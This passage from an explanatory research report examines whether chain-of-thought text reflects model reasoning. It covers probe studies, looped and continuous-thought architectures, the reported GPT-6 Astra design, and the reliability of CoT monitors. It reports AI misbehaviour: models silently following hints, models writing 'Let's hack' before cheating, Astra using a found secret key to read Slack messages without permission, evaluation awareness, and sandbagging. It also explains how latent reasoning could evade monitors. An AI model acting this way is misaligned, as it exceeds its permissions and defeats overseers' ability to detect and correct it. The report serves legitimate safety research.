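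| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The text mattered most on algebra and hardly at all on easy science questions, which the model could answer without it. But on LogiQA, cutting the written reasoning changed about a quarter of the answers, although that reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. Text can therefore change a model's answers without making them more accurate, so a small accuracy gain from CoT does not show that the text has no effect.

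Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helped because of information hidden in its wording. They had another model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the original model continue. Accuracy barely changed, so the ordinary meaning of the text probably mattered more than any hidden code.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. In another test, on sums of 2 to 16 numbers, written reasoning changed the answer less often when the sum was easier or the model was larger. The third position predicts this, because larger models can do more of the computation in a single pass.

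*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two tests that edit a model's written steps. Cutting the text short tests whether the model needs it, while planting an error tests whether the text constrains what the model writes next. Neither test works well if the last line still states the original answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small Qwen models given a finished solution tended to copy the answer stated in it without retracing the steps. A researcher who changes a middle step but leaves the last line alone may therefore see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that the step did not matter. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model write the rest of the solution itself.

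The same paper gave the models longer and longer beginnings of correct solutions to GSM8K word problems. The models could rarely give the answer from a short beginning, and became more accurate as they saw more steps. The steps contributed to the answer while these models were producing them, even though the models could ignore them in a finished solution.

A model sometimes writes down a wrong value and then continues with the correct one. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. The model must have obtained the 13 in a way that the trace does not describe.

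### Clues that take work to use

METR replied to the hint studies in August 2025, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything about it, because attention can copy the letter from the prompt in a single pass. A model's failure to mention such a hint is therefore weak evidence about reasoning that it can only do by writing.

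METR gave models clues of varying complexity to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that it was using one. The chain did not have to be complete, because if a model has to decode a clue in writing, the decoding shows that it is using the clue even if it never says so.

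A study of newer models mostly supports METR's finding. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They repeated a 2025 experiment, similar to METR's, that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models. For each model, they chose 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in data attached to the question. A complex hint pointed to a wrong answer through modular arithmetic that the model had to work out.

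The researchers measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 percentage points with simple hints and 5 with complex ones. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, but for most of them the difference with complex hints was very small. Qwen3.5-122B had the largest difference with complex hints, 17 points, but the researchers had given it a different kind of complex hint.

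Dhoot and colleagues cannot separate two possible explanations for a low rate of secretly following hints. A model may have been unable to decode the hint silently, or it may have become less willing to follow a wrong answer once it had to reason about it openly. In either case, if a model does not follow the hint, we cannot test whether its text would have revealed that it had. Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore the most useful example, because it often followed complex hints and almost always disclosed doing so.

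Dhoot and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy with and without CoT to measure how much it needed written reasoning to decode five kinds of hint. The results varied greatly by model. Most models needed to write out the multiplication of large numbers, and doing so raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A hint that today's models must decode in writing may therefore be simple enough for a later model to decode without writing.

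Models also tended to write out the decoding when they did not need to. For every combination of model and hint type, the model followed the hint without acknowledging it at most 30% of the time, even when it could decode the hint in a single pass. These traces were informative, although the text may not have been necessary. The researchers suspect that training has made writing out the decoding a habit, and note that they never told the models to conceal anything.

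Training can also make a trace less complete while making the model harder to mislead. Dhoot and colleagues tested the open model OLMo-3 at successive stages of training, using 100 exam questions and simple hints. After it had learned to imitate written examples of reasoning, the model followed hints most often but also acknowledged doing so most often. Its trace would often reach the right answer, note that the hint differed, and describe switching to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trains a model to prefer some responses over others, it followed fewer hints but more often presented the hinted answer as its own conclusion. Reinforcement learning reduced hint-following further but did not restore the earlier rate of acknowledgment. These results come from one model family.

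### When the answer becomes readable inside the model

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model while it is still writing. They train a probe, a small network that predicts the final answer from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds long before the text states the answer, the later text may not have been needed to produce it.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first titled *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*) did this on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model trained specially on the tasks. In the parity task, the model says whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence, while writing out a running count. With the smaller model, the probe gave the right answer an average probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 at the three steps before the last, no better than chance. The probability rose to 0.97 after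 the model had counted the last digit. Qwen3-32B showed almost the same pattern.

These models therefore produced the answer through the written count. A transformer with only a few layers can in principle compute parity in one pass, so this does not show that parity requires written steps. But Xu and colleagues found that the models were close to chance when they had to answer at once, so the models had not learned to compute parity in one pass.

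On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave with reasoning turned off, and far less accurate than its answers after reasoning. Xu and colleagues regard them as rough impressions of the answer that don't come from a worked-out plan. They also used the probe to decide when to skip reasoning. With Qwen3-32B and a strict threshold, they skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and no parity questions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

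Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared probes with the written text more directly, using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. At many points in each trace, they applied a probe, made the model stop and answer, and asked a second model, which saw only the text so far, whether the first had settled on an answer. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, but the second model could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

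The researchers measured how much faster or slower the probe's accuracy rose than the reader's over a trace. Zero means that both accuracies rose at the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's results differ sharply between the two benchmarks. The difference is smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose internal state and text still diverged noticeably on hard questions.

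In one MMLU trace, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In another trace, the question was what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched to the correct one at the same point that the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

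In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. In these traces, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation less than half as often per step as in the others. Expressions of doubt in the text therefore gave some indication of real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues found that a change in the text could come before or after the internal change, depending on the model and the questions.

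They also used the probe to stop the model early. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the performance. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half of the tokens and also kept 97% of the performance. So even on hard questions, much of the text came after the answer was available. This later text can still be useful for checking, but it did not produce most of those answers.

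Model size had a similar effect to the one Lanham and colleagues found. On MMLU, the probe could decode the answer early in the trace for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. For the smallest model DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Studies of choices, as opposed to exam questions, give mixed results. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to a model's internal vectors before it had written any reasoning, and could sometimes predict whether it would call an outside tool. When they altered the vectors along the direction the probe had found, they reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The text that followed often justified the new choice. This is stronger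 evidence than a probe alone provides, because changing the internal state changed the behaviour.

Hint use can also be predictable before reasoning begins. In a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, reported in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes run at that point predicted it as well as a monitor that read the whole trace. *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, studied models that choose whether to act or hold back, and their decision was no easier to predict three-quarters of the way through the reasoning than from the text alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 up to that point and 0.976 at the end.

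### What the probes are reading

*Why2Speak* points out that a probe near the end of a trace may just detect what the text has already stated. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a related problem in the middle of a trace. When a model is about to write the name of an option, its internal vectors have to contain that name, whether or not the model will choose that option. A probe's result could therefore reflect the next word rather than a settled decision.

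To separate the candidate a model is about to write from its final answer, one experiment used puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates and rejects all but one. Two probes were applied to the same vectors in Qwen3.5-4B, taken at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. The first probe predicted the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy (chance was 23%). The second, trained to predict the final answer, was 22.1% accurate (chance was 19%). The answer was still unreadable sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion, but one token before, the probe was right 86% of the time.

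On MMLU, Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They used a different model, Qwen3-8B, and a probe that could attend to the whole trace so far, as the probes in *Reasoning Theater* could. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would name. Because they changed the model, the task and the probe together, they cannot say which change reversed the result. Still, it is unlikely that the early answers Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU were only the next option the model would name, especially because DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answers when they made it stop and choose.

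A probe's failure to read an answer is also weak evidence that the answer is absent. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes, which look at one token at a time, did no better than chance on traces where their own probes succeeded. When probes can read the answer only late in the trace, the evidence that the written steps produced it is strongest on tasks such as parity, where the model also fails if it has to answer immediately.

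### From easy questions to hard ones

If a model gives the same answer with its reasoning removed, one pass was enough for that question. Most of the evidence that written steps do not produce the answer is of this kind, and it comes from questions that models answer well without writing, such as school science and general knowledge. It supports the view that a single pass produces the answers to those questions. It cannot show the same for questions on which the model is close to chance without written steps, because the model has no finished answer before it writes them.

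Whether a model can leave out a step depends on how hard that step is, which can differ from how hard the question is. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, models followed simple hints on graduate-level science questions without mentioning them, because copying a letter is easy however difficult the question. Similarly, a model could need a thousand written steps to carry out a plan and still leave out a bias that made it choose the plan, because acting on the bias takes no computation. The text would then cause the answer but still be incomplete.

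A problem's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to whether the written steps produce the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found traces on hard mathematics problems in which a model jumped to the correct answer through a step that made no sense, and presented the result as proved. When the researchers showed the model that step separately, it classified the step as illogical. The invalid step cannot have justified the answer, so the model must have recalled it, guessed it or worked it out without writing down how. But many such problems have a short final answer and a long proof. Reaching the answer without a valid argument shows that the model did not need the proof to find the answer, but does not show whether it could have produced the proof in a single pass.

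## Models that reason in series without text

A chain of thought lengthens serial computation because each written token is fed back into the bottom layer of the network. Some models return results from high layers to low ones without text, either by running the same layers several times before each token or by using the final layer's output vector as the next input. These models can work through many dependent steps without writing any of them, so a problem that needs long serial reasoning doesn't necessarily need a chain of thought.

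### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka illustrates this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 with 22 layers. The vectors for the prompt pass through layers 1 to 22, then the model feeds the output of layer 22 back into layer 1 for a second pass through all 22 layers. The model converts the last vector into scores for the next token only after this second pass. Each token therefore gets 44 layers of processing, although the model stores weights for only 22.

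Looping saves memory for weights, but takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers would. It saves no memory for attention, because the vectors differ between rounds and the model has to store separate keys and values for each. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the rounds, which halved that storage but made the model worse. Adding a third round improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

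The number of loops can also vary by token. In the Universal Transformer, a looped design from 2018, a small trained function estimates after each loop whether a token needs more processing, so some tokens can stop early.

Geiping and colleagues took looping much further in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their 3.5-billion-parameter model, Huginn, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 when answering questions, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026). Running more loops on a hard question serves the same purpose as writing a longer chain of thought, but produces no text to read. Because the loops pass no extra state from one token to the next, the longest unwritten chain is still limited to roughly the depth of one loop times the number of loops, however long the text gets.

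### Using a vector as the next input

Hao and colleagues at Meta removed that limit in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They named their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model chooses a token after each pass, looks up the vector for that token and feeds that vector into the bottom layer. Coconut feeds the vector from the top layer directly into the bottom layer as the next input, without choosing a token. It repeats this for a number of steps and then returns to producing text.

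Each continuous thought adds one full pass through the model's layers to the serial chain. A 96-layer model that takes 1,000 such steps can build a chain about 96,000 layers long without producing a readable token. Looping the same model four times gives a chain of only 384 layers.

A continuous thought can also carry more information than a token. For example, when a model searches a network for a route, a vector can represent several candidate routes at once, while a written step usually names one point. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that Coconut can explore several lines of reasoning at the same time.

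### The same number of steps, with and without text

Xu and Sato compared CoT with looping and Coconut, which they group together as latent thought. They treat a calculation as a graph in which each operation depends on earlier ones. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions on three levels: four, then two, then one. A model using CoT takes seven steps because it writes one result per token, while a latent model takes three because it can do all the additions on a level at once.

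In general, CoT needs steps in proportion to the size of the calculation, while latent thought needs steps in proportion to its depth. The million-gate circuit with 20 levels would take a million written tokens with CoT but about 20 loops with latent thought. The latent model would have to be much larger, though. In Xu and Sato's construction, its parameters grow with the size of the calculation because it has to handle a whole level at once. A model that writes out its steps avoids this growth because it handles one operation at a time.

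They then compared what each method can solve in the same number of steps. TC^k circuits use the same gates as TC0 circuits, but their depth can grow with (log n)^k. If the model can get wider as the input grows, latent thought with about (log n)^k steps solves exactly the problems in TC^k. CoT with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1).

The proof for CoT divides the chain into blocks of about log n tokens. Li and colleagues had already shown that a constant-depth circuit can compute one block. There are (log n)^(k−1) blocks, so a circuit of about that depth can compute the whole chain. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10, so a hundred steps correspond to a depth of about 100 for latent thought and about 10 for CoT, ignoring constant factors.

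This gap exists only if TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, which theorists believe but have not proved. The gap is also probably smaller at realistic sizes, because the shallow circuit must check every possible block of ten tokens, which no machine could do.

The comparison counts a loop and a token as one step each, although a loop recomputes every position in the text and a new token adds only one position. Xu and Sato defend this by noting that hardware is partly idle while a model writes one token at a time, so they expect a loop to take about as long as a token despite the extra arithmetic. Their result is therefore about waiting time more than total computation.

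They also trained looped transformers and CoT models on four tasks that have parallel shortcuts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 CoT steps | 64 CoT steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements, as in the cup problem | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a route exists among 32 points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
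| Finding the fewest edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

On the cup problem, the looped model failed with four loops and was perfect with six, the number of rounds needed to combine 64 items in pairs. CoT failed with 16 steps and succeeded with 32. Looping reached high accuracy in fewer steps on all four tasks, but CoT with 64 steps was slightly better on two of them. Xu and Sato did not test Coconut because they found looped models easier to train.

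### What randomness adds to written steps

CoT's one remaining advantage over latent thought in this analysis comes from randomness. A model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so a chain of thought can carry out a randomised algorithm. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, makes no random choices until it produces an output token.

A model can estimate how many settings of 100 switches satisfy a rule such as "switches 1 and 2 are on, or switch 3 is off" by writing down random settings, checking each one and working out the share that pass, which for this rule should be close to five-eighths. Computer scientists have refined this method to handle rules that hardly any settings satisfy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refined version gets within a fraction ε of the true count, in time polynomial in the length of the rule, 1/ε and log(1/δ).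 No known deterministic method has a comparable guarantee for this family of rules.

Xu and Sato proved that CoT can solve some counting problems of this kind that latent thought cannot, even with polynomially many steps. Their proof assumes that randomised approximation is more powerful than deterministic approximation. That assumption is shakier than those behind most results about transformers, because many complexity theorists expect every efficient randomised algorithm to have an efficient deterministic equivalent. Giving a latent model random numbers would also probably remove the difference.

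In an experiment on colouring the points of a network, the CoT model spread its answers fairly evenly over the valid colourings, while the looped model concentrated its answers on a small subset. So randomness may help in practice even if it is unnecessary in theory.

### Measuring the depth between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed comparing these designs by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that a system can run between one human-readable point and the next. In a standard transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so the measure covers a single forward pass. Counting layers is a poor way to make this comparison because a layer can contain different operations in different models.

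Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a simple function to one number. Adding up n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add pairs of numbers in parallel and then do the same with the sums.

The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and then applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero (one step), for a total of two. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (one step), adds the four products in pairs (two steps) and applies the same function (one step), for a total of four. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but doesn't apply the function, so it takes three steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

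For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the same method gives a depth of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, and at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens the depth is 11,662. The smallest of the four Gemma 3 models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured has one billion parameters and a depth of 4,490, so the 27B model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth.

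All these figures are upper bounds. A network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is usually intractable. Any such circuit gives an upper bound, which a shallower one may lower. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote software to calculate depth, and it gives 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B because it counts separately some additions that a person can combine into a larger sum. A trained model may also leave much of its depth unused, so the figures bound how much serial reasoning it could do out of sight but don't measure how much it does.

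The differences between architectures are much larger than these uncertainties. The table applies Brown-Cohen and colleagues' growth formulas, without their constant factors, to a model with L = 100 layers and vectors of D = 8,192 numbers. C is the number of continuous thoughts, set here to half the number of tokens, T.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | T = 16,384 | T = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
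| Standard transformer | L(log₂ T + log₂ D) | 2,700 | 2,800 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log₂ D | 214,000 | 427,000 |
| Continuous thought | L·C(log₂ T + log₂ D) | 22 million | 46 million |

A transformer's attention reaches all earlier tokens at once, so longer texts add little to its serial depth. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so each token adds a step. With continuous thought, each token of reasoning adds a pass through all the layers. If a model stores internal vectors in a permanent memory and builds on them in later sessions, its serial depth has no limit that depends on L, T and D.

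### What counts as readable

The depth of 22 million depends on the assumption that nobody can read a continuous thought. If a tool such as the logit lens could reliably translate each thought into text, each would count as a readable point, and the depth would fall to 2,700.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to make the judgement. One is to test whether an observer can use the information at that point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask what training rewarded there. If the model learned to imitate human writing at that point, its words probably mean roughly what they mean to people. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, because it rewards a chain of thought for leading to correct answers even if a reader couldn't follow it.

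Text diffusion models revise a whole draft over many rounds, so their depth can depend heavily on whether the intermediate drafts count as readable. If every one does, the depth is that of a single round rather than of all the rounds combined. But a half-finished draft may not lay out an argument the way a chain of thought often does, even when every word in it is English.

In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter rule, which they set out two months later in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). Under this rule, a point counts as readable only if the model was initially trained to produce material there that humans can understand, such as prose, code or images. Almost every token it can output must get its meaning from that training or have a simple assigned meaning, such as marking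 the end of a text. Developers must also not have altered the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data.

Continuous thoughts fail this test because they are not tokens from the original vocabulary. A chain of thought written in new tokens with no link to human language also fails, even though each token is a discrete symbol. Sheffield and colleagues also rule out any point through which training sends error signals back from later steps. Such training can reshape a vector into whatever is most useful to the next step, and nothing keeps the result close to human language.

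A developer can apply this rule before training begins, because it depends only on the architecture, the training plan and the intended use. It can therefore help the developer decide whether to build a model at all. Testing how well observers can follow the reasoning requires a model that already reasons.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17), where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the length of the text in tokens. With 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, this comes to 8,300. Running the whole model four times per token would raise it to 33,200, and 1,000 continuous thoughts would raise it to 8.3 million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years.

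Looping is not alarming in itself by this measure, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But a developer can add loops much more easily than layers, and one variant of looping would increase depth far more than the number of loops suggests. If all the loops shared one set of stored keys and values, an early loop at one token could read what a late loop produced at the previous token. The longest unreadable chain would then grow with the length of the text, as it does in a recurrent network.

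Settling the question in advance means that the measure doesn't account for what training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its measured depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability and no-CoT performance. They also acknowledge that the measure can give too high a score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, scores high mainly because it contains long chains of very small calculations.

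### The report about GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The publication said the technique had caused concern inside OpenAI, and that the company was limiting how much it used the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called for preserving readable reasoning.

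Jakub Pachocki replied on X on 2 September that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

Four days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. The essay does not mention recurrent depth. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reported that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI,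 likewise attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than architecture. According to *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), the company's position is that looping had some effect on monitorability, but not a major one.

Pachocki's statement does not confirm that Astra is a looped model. Raschka notes that adding ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well, though he thinks looping is highly likely. Kahn comes closer to confirming it, reporting that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much the model uses the looped design.

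Looped transformers can still write a chain of thought, and some of the early alarm also rested on a misunderstanding of this. Kahn wrote that their only natural-language output is the final answer. As Raschka explains, the loops add computation before each token, just as extra layers would. The model may then need fewer written steps, which would also happen if OpenAI made it larger.

### Reasons to doubt OpenAI's account

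GPT-4 is hard to use as a reference for depth because OpenAI has not published its architecture, so outsiders cannot turn "a factor of two" into a number. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating the depth of a secret model as a multiple of a public model's depth. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those later models, and that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth.

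A change of that size could greatly increase Astra's no-CoT time horizon. The Think Fast study of these horizons also looked at open models, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites its estimate that a model needs 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If that held for Astra, twice the depth would multiply the horizon by about 6, and three times the depth by about 18. In the UK AI Security Institute's test on competition mathematics, which OpenAI published, Astra's horizon was almost nine times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater depth could in principle account for all of that gain.

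That calculation shows only that OpenAI's statement about depth is consistent with a large effect. The researchers have little confidence in the 1.3 figure because the open models also differed in other ways. Repeating the same layers probably also helps less than adding new ones. Better pretraining, which OpenAI cites, could explain the same gain, and the perplexity of OpenAI's models had started to fall much faster several months earlier.

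*Astra is hard to monitor* argues instead that monitorability fell further than earlier trends in capability would predict. It also notes that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces such control. Something does seem to have changed, but the cause need not be the architecture, since changes in training data or methods could have had the same result. OpenAI cannot rule out the architecture on general grounds either, because its own study of the model lifecycle found that some architecture changes improve no-CoT reasoning. It would have to compare Astra with a similar model that has no loops, and it has not published such a comparison. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still considered the cause of the drop in monitorability unclear.

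Ryan Greenblatt's main objection is that Pachocki's statement doesn't rule out more loops in later models. It would be true even if Astra had an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now and could raise with little or no further training. Huginn's use of 64 loops shows that this can work, but the wider evidence is mixed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a survey of looped models that Anthropic's model Fable wrote at the author's request. The survey cites a study in which ordinary looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. Larger models have tended to use few loops. Loopie, the largest in the survey with 20 billion parameters, uses two. If that pattern holds at Astra's scale, developers would have little reason to add many more.

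Researchers also disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never runs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable words. Roger put one pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, which would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving, also a safety researcher, considers such limits far too loose. Experts in circuit complexity told Irving that a limit on depth gives real assurance only if it is very low. The number of loops allowed also depends on how operations are counted. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, a single pass of Gemma 3 27B can take up to 11,662 steps, so the same limit would allow only eight loops.

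## What each answer means for monitoring reasoning traces

Developers run monitors alongside AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. A monitor is usually another language model that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and flags anything suspicious. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The chain of thought is good evidence only if a misbehaving agent is likely to write something relevant in it, and that depends on why models write out their reasoning.

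### Necessity and habit

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect reasoning traces to be useful for monitoring. The argument from necessity is that the most severe misbehaviour, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably requires a lot of planning, and a standard transformer has to use the written text as working memory when a plan is long enough. Models also learn in pretraining to use language much as people do, so people can usually understand what they write.

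The theorems about fixed depth support only the claim that long chains must pass through the text. The claim about planning is a judgement about which tasks are dangerous. The claim about readability is an observation about current models and could stop being true. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models drifted away from readable English when training rewarded only the outcome.

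The argument from habit, which Korbak and colleagues call propensity, is that models often write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without writing. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a model that has learned to keep bad intentions out of its answers has had less pressure to keep them out of its reasoning. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before cheating in training or sabotaging a task.

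Reading a model's reasoning can also show that a test is misleading. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether its aims match what its developers intend).

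Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the past success of monitoring came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much came from their habit of doing so. The difference matters because the need and the habit could disappear for different reasons.

### Three cases

If a model cannot do a task without written steps, the steps will be there to monitor whenever it succeeds. Training the model to be brief or telling it about the monitor cannot remove them without making it fail at the task. This guarantee lasts only until a later model can do the task without writing the steps.

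If one pass is enough, monitoring depends on the model's habit of writing out reasoning it could do without writing. Monitoring can still catch misbehaviour, but a clean trace is much weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be if the model had to write out its steps. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the agent's text reveals the misbehaviour 95% of the time, the chance that a run with a clean trace contains misbehaviour is about 0.05%. If the text reveals it only 30% of the time, the chance is about 0.7%, not far below the 1% chance before anyone read the trace.

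A model's habit of writing out its reasoning can also change without warning. Korbak and colleagues say this could happen if training penalizes long reasoning or if the model is aware that someone is reading it. Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out how they decoded a hint even when they could decode it in one pass. A developer who relies on that tendency has to test for it again in each new model.

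If a model can do long serial work in its internal vectors, it doesn't have to write out its reasoning even on the hardest tasks, so monitors can no longer rely on seeing it. A few extra loops only increase how much serial work a looped model can do before it has to write. With continuous thoughts, a model may never have to write at the lengths of reasoning that matter. It might still write out its reasoning, but only as a learned tendency. Redwood Research (2026) warns of a similar problem with groups of agents that exchange internal vectors instead of written messages, because people could lose the ability to read what the agents tell each other.

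One model can fall under more than one of these cases on the same task. For example, an agent might need to write out a long calculation, but could then decide in a single pass what to do with the result and mention that decision only out of habit.

### Harm that takes little reasoning

The argument from necessity does not apply to harmful acts that are easy. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret key in its settings and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission. Doing this takes a few steps, most of which are ordinary parts of debugging.

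Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think many of the most severe risks require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call the question open. They also expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks, because a single bad decision in such a task can do serious harm.

However, acts that are easy for a model to carry out are often easy to detect. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can flag many severe kinds of misbehaviour from the actions alone. For example, a monitor that saw Astra use the key would not need to read Astra's reasoning to flag it.

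The worst case for a monitor is an act that takes little reasoning and looks innocent. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test or on safety research. A deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake and takes little computation to choose. The chain of thought would be the most useful evidence here, but the model can sandbag without writing out its reasoning.

### Necessary text that leaves out the motive

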